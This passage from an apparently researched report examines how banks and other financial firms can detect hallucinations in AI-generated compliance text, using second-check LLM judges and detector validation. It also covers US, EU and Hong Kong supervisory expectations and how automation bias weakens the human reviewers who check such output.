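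Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, checked answers to medical questions for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar in two stages. First, Lynx-70B, a model built to detect hallucinations, compared each answer with passages from medical guidelines. It often flagged responses that were only incomplete or that declined to answer, and Ren puts its precision at 36% to 57%. GPT-5 then reread every flagged answer and kept only the flags for contradictions and unsupported additions. For one version of Gemma 4, Lynx flagged about 170 of 2,989 answers, and GPT-5 kept 79 of those flags.

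To estimate what Lynx had missed, Ren had GPT-5 check 50 of the passed answers for each combination of model and prompt. Scaling up the results gave hallucination rates of 19% to 96%, compared with 1% to 7% after the two stages. Ren considers the higher rates unreliable because GPT-5 counted sound medical advice as unsupported if it was missing from the three passages provided, and longer answers contain more such advice. It may be right not to count sound advice as hallucination when the reader is a midwife, but a compliance check is meant to find statements without support in the source, even true ones. By that standard, Lynx may have missed a great many.

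The clearest test of a second check comes from cardiology. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer questions from memory and GPT-4.1-mini check the claims against European guidelines. They reviewed all 606 flags by hand and found that 284 were real hallucinations and 235 were the checker's mistakes. The other 87 were claims that matched another source or a different version of the guidelines.

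GPT-5.4 rechecked the same flags. It confirmed 234 of the 284 real hallucinations (82%), but also 113 of the 235 mistaken flags (48%). Precision rose from 47% to 61%, but 50 real hallucinations would have dropped out of the review queue. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, which may have biased it towards accepting some of them.

A second checker helps much less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. *HALLMARK* also found that models with similar tendencies to flag too much or too little make correlated errors, so combining them adds little independent evidence. The table shows the effect of applying a second check to the 928 flags from the opening example.

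| Design | Flags left to review | Real errors among them | Errors missed in total | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second check | 928 | 351 | 39 | 77 |
| Second check with 90% recall and a 6% false positive rate, independent | 351 | 316 | 74 | 29 |
| Second check that performs as GPT-5.4 did in cardiology | 566 | 289 | 101 | 47 |

Neither version is worth using to discard flags if an error costs $2,000. About 6% of the claims that the independent check discards are wrong, as are 17% of those that the cardiology version discards, and both shares are far above 0.3%. A second check that removes 94% of the false alarms would have to keep 99.5% of the real errors to get below 0.3%. The bank would do better to use the second model to decide which flags to read first.

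A second model can also look for errors among the claims that the first one accepted. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 rechecked 300 accepted claims and disputed 11. A doctor who couldn't see the verdicts judged 3 of those 11 wrong, compared with 2 of 89 chosen at random from the undisputed claims. From these results, Masimov and colleagues estimate that about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, with a range of 95 to 963. If that estimate is right, the first checker caught only about 39% of the errors. Disputed claims are a good place for a reviewer to start, but the 2.2% error rate in the undisputed sample is still about seven times the rate at which review becomes worthwhile.

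## What do financial supervisors expect, and can human reviewers deliver it?

US supervisors have not set a maximum hallucination rate for compliance text. They hold a firm responsible for what it files and what it tells clients, whether a person or a model wrote the text. Most firms meet that responsibility by having an employee read the text before it goes out. Experiments on people who check mostly correct work suggest that this employee will miss many of the errors.

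### Brokers and advisers in the United States

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokers. Its existing rules apply to AI-generated text, and DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) lists those on supervision, communications, record-keeping and fair dealing as the ones FINRA considers most relevant. If a model invents a fee in a letter to a client, for example, the firm has sent a misleading communication and may also have failed to supervise it.

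FINRA also suggests testing the tools and monitoring prompts and outputs, according to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms’ Use of GenAI* (2025), and firms may have to retain AI-generated content. To reconstruct a disputed answer, a firm would need the answer itself, the passages given to the model, the detector's score, the reviewer's decision, and the versions of the rulebook, model and detector used.

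FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of its annual oversight report, defines hallucinations as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. This definition depends on whether the information is true, not whether a source document supports it, so a firm that reports its detector's recall to FINRA should explain whether it measured false claims or unsupported ones. The difference matters because FINRA's members most often use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them, and a summary can be faithful to an outdated document and still be wrong.

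*FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA's new oversight report, published on 7 December 2026, pays special attention to agents, which carry out several steps with little or no human involvement. FINRA warns that agents can compound hallucinated errors. If an agent misreads a balance in its first step, everything it later calculates from that balance will be consistent but wrong. The safeguards FINRA suggests include detailed activity logs, limited access to systems and clear authority to shut an agent down.

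The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees investment advisers as well as brokers, is less specific. The examination priorities that the SEC (2026) announced in October include compliance programs and emerging technologies. Almazora (2026) points out in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* that the list now refers to "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. The new term gives advisers no guidance on how to check a generated client letter. According to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026), the SEC's director of investment management has told advisers not to wait for guidance. Many seem to be waiting anyway, since Shaw (2026) reports in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that few firms have clear policies on human oversight of AI.

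### The banking agencies left generative AI out

US banks have had guidance on managing the risk of faulty models since 2011. In April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but includes non-generative AI models.

The agencies don't mention hallucination detectors. Applying their definitions to the methods described so far gives an odd result.

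| Component | Covered by the guidance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that writes the text | No | Generative |
| LLM judge | No | Generative |
| Entailment model such as DeBERTa | Probably | Non-generative AI that produces probabilities |
| Logistic regression that combines several signals | Probably | Statistical model |
| Probe on a language model's activations | Unclear | Statistical classifier that depends on a generative model |
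| Recalculation with a fixed formula | No | The definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software |

A bank's model-risk program could thus cover a small entailment model but not the model that writes the text or the LLM judge. It would be a mistake to choose the judge for that reason, because the agencies say that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. Stanley (2026) likewise argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to deal with the risks.

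The guidance isn't binding, even for the models it covers. The agencies won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, also rescinds a 2021 statement on models used in anti-money-laundering work. A bank that drafts suspicious activity reports with a language model therefore has less official guidance to follow than it had a year ago.

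More guidance may be coming. The agencies said in April that they would soon ask banks for information about their use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, though such a request doesn't create any rules. It was still only planned in June, when *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (The Financial Express, 2026) described closer supervision of the technology.

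### The European Union and Hong Kong

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In finance, the high-risk list covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness and those that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It does not include answering staff questions about rules, summarising filings or drafting suspicious activity reports, so most compliance drafting is not a high-risk use.

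The boundary depends on what a system is for. If a bank builds a text generator into its credit-scoring system to explain why it refused applicants, as in the American Express test, the generator could be part of a high-risk system. The duties for listed uses such as credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing them must be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. The experiments below give little reason to think that this awareness is enough.

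Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission dealt with hallucination more directly in a November 2024 circular. The regulator treats the use of generative language models for investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk and expects a person to check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises banks, asked in August 2024 for a person to stay in control during the early stage of customer-facing uses.

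International bodies have so far only made recommendations. In November 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together national authorities, published 12 "sound practices" for firms that adopt AI (Hodge, 2026, *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*).

### What validating a detector would take

The US guidance excludes generative AI, but its principles for validating a model suit any detector. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies expect a bank to test a model before first use, compare its outputs with real outcomes and keep monitoring it. They consider models that help meet regulatory requirements generally riskier than others, so a detector for compliance text would face stricter expectations. They also expect a bank to validate products it buys, even if the vendor keeps the code and training data secret.

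The real outcome for a detector is whether each claim was a hallucination, so the bank needs people to label claims from its own documents. It should first write down its definition of a hallucination. Two careful annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels in the contract study by Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, and a bank that leaves the definition open can expect similar disagreement.

Finding enough errors takes the most labour. To estimate a recall of about 90% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, a bank needs about 140 hallucinations. If 0.5% of its claims are hallucinations, it would have to label a random sample of roughly 28,000 claims, which would take about 2,300 hours at five minutes each. Estimating recall separately for six types of error would take about 830 hallucinations, and an even larger sample of claims if some types are rare.

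Labeling everything the detector flags plus a random sample of what it passes takes less time. If 50 of 10,000 claims are hallucinations, a detector with 90% recall and a 6% false positive rate flags 642 claims, 45 of them hallucinations. The bank labels those and a random 1,000 of the 9,358 passed claims, which takes 137 hours. The sample has a 57% chance of containing none of the five missed hallucinations. In that case, the bank can be 95% confident only that the hallucination rate among passed claims is below about 0.3%. That allows for up to 28 missed hallucinations, so the detector's recall could be anywhere from 62% to 100%.

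A bank can plant errors in correct text to get as many examples of every type as it wants. But planted errors can be far too easy to detect, as Sinha's swapped answers were. The bank should copy errors its own systems have made, including the surrounding wording.

The test set also has to weight the error types properly. Suppose a detector catches 95% of wrong numbers and 60% of invented details. If 80% of the errors in the test set are wrong numbers and the rest are invented details, its recall is 88%. If 90% of the errors in ordinary use are invented details, its recall falls to about 64%. Such a shift is realistic, because the Korean financial chatbot invented details far more often than it got numbers wrong. If recall is reported for each error type, the bank can recalculate overall recall when the mix changes.

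The mix is likely to change whenever the bank replaces the writing model. To detect the change, the bank needs a fresh sample of the new model's text, because the new model wrote none of the examples in a fixed, older set. The fixed set is still useful when the detector, its prompt or its threshold changes, because the bank can compare results on identical claims. Vendor contracts should require notice of model updates so the bank knows when to test.

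The agencies also want banks to consider risks that affect several models at once. Such risks arise when the model that writes the text and the model that judges it come from the same family, or when a detector is trained on labels from the model it will check. Using another related model to label the test data would add to the risk, so people should label at least part of that data.

### How well do people catch rare errors?

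Bank leaders have begun to doubt human review as the final check on AI output. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports their concern about automation complacency, in which bored workers miss mistakes by models that are usually right. If 0.5% of claims are wrong and a reviewer spends five minutes on each claim, the reviewer will encounter an error about once every 17 hours.

Errors are easier to miss when they are rare, even without AI. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in crowded images that resembled luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything learn to stop searching sooner. Reading a rule takes longer than glancing at an image, so the figures may not carry over to text, but the incentive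 to stop early is the same.

Reviewers do even worse when they are given a wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to standard diagnostic categories. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
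|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than the others, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. If something similar happens in compliance, a bank should not assign its most junior staff to check generated text, even though the work is dull.

Better AI can also make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 CVs with AI recommendations of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one, spent less time on each CV, and were more likely to accept the recommendation.

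Whether a bank should keep a worse writing model so that its reviewers stay alert depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose again that the bank has 10,000 claims and a detector with 90% recall, and that reviewers read only the claims it flags.

| Writing model | Errors | Share of flagged errors that reviewers catch | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 80% | 28 |
| Slightly better | 80 | 60% | 37 |
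| Much better | 20 | 0% | 20 |

A small reduction in the errors that reach reviewers can leave more errors in the final reports if it makes the reviewers careless. If the reduction is large enough, the final reports will have fewer errors even if the reviewers catch nothing. But reviewers who catch nothing are not a control, and a bank that tells its supervisor that a person checks every report would give a false impression of safety.

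*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how 2,784 participants reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants' attitudes towards AI predicted their performance better than demographics did. Sceptical participants found more errors, and enthusiasts accepted more wrong suggestions. Paying participants for accuracy did not improve it. When participants had to correct the errors they found, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because accepting a suggestion was less work.

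Compliance software often creates the same incentive. If rejecting a claim means filling in a form and writing a replacement, a tired reviewer has a reason to decide that the claim is fine. Reviewers might catch more errors if they could mark a claim as doubtful with one click and leave the correction to someone else.

None of these experiments used compliance officers or financial rules. The FinGround pilot comes closest, and its analysts probably noticed little more than a third of the hallucinations that the system missed. They were using the answers for their work, not searching for errors, so a dedicated reviewer would probably do better.

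### Which remedies work?

Airport security has the longest experience with seeded errors. Screening software inserts images of weapons into luggage scans, so screeners see threats more often and their supervisors can measure how many they catch. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. The practice mainly made people more willing to report a target, so it also raised false alarms. That is usually a good trade for a compliance team, since a false alarm takes a few minutes to check.

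Seeding also measures the reviewer's chance of catching an error, which is an input to the cost rule. If a reviewer catches 80 of 100 seeded errors, the true rate is probably between 71% and 87%. With one seeded error in every 50 claims, the reviewer has to check 5,000 claims to encounter 100. The results depend on the quality of the seeded errors, because a reviewer who notices that they are always wrong numbers will look for wrong numbers.

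If false statements are added to a report that a bank is about to file, the bank could file them by mistake. They should go into a copy instead, or software should block the report until it has removed every one.

The FinGround analysts found that links to evidence save a lot of time, but reviewers may trust a claim because it has a link, without opening the link. It may be safer to display the source passage beside the claim so that reviewers can easily compare the two. Even then, they see only the passage the software selected, and may miss an exception that appears many pages away.

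In the test by Bedi and colleagues, a detector's flags helped clinicians more with omissions than with hallucinations. A detector may also do harm through the claims it doesn't flag. If the software marks those claims with a green tick, reviewers could easily treat the tick as a suggestion to accept them, with the same effect as the wrong categories in the mammography study.

Asking people to think first reduces their overreliance on AI more than explaining the AI's answer does. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 participants. Some had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it or request it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who received a suggestion with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a bank that chooses its review software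 by asking staff which version they prefer may pick a less effective one.

For a sample of claims, a compliance team could ask reviewers to decide whether the source supports the claim before they see the detector's verdict. Doing this for every claim would use up most of the time the detector saves.

A second reviewer makes it possible to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose two people check the same documents separately. One finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 errors appear in both lists. The first reviewer found 10 of the 15 errors the second found, or two thirds. If the first reviewer also found two thirds of all the errors, there are about 30 in total. Together the two found 25, so about five remain. This estimate assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently. In practice, both are more likely to miss subtle errors, such as a dropped qualifier, so the true number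 left is probably higher.
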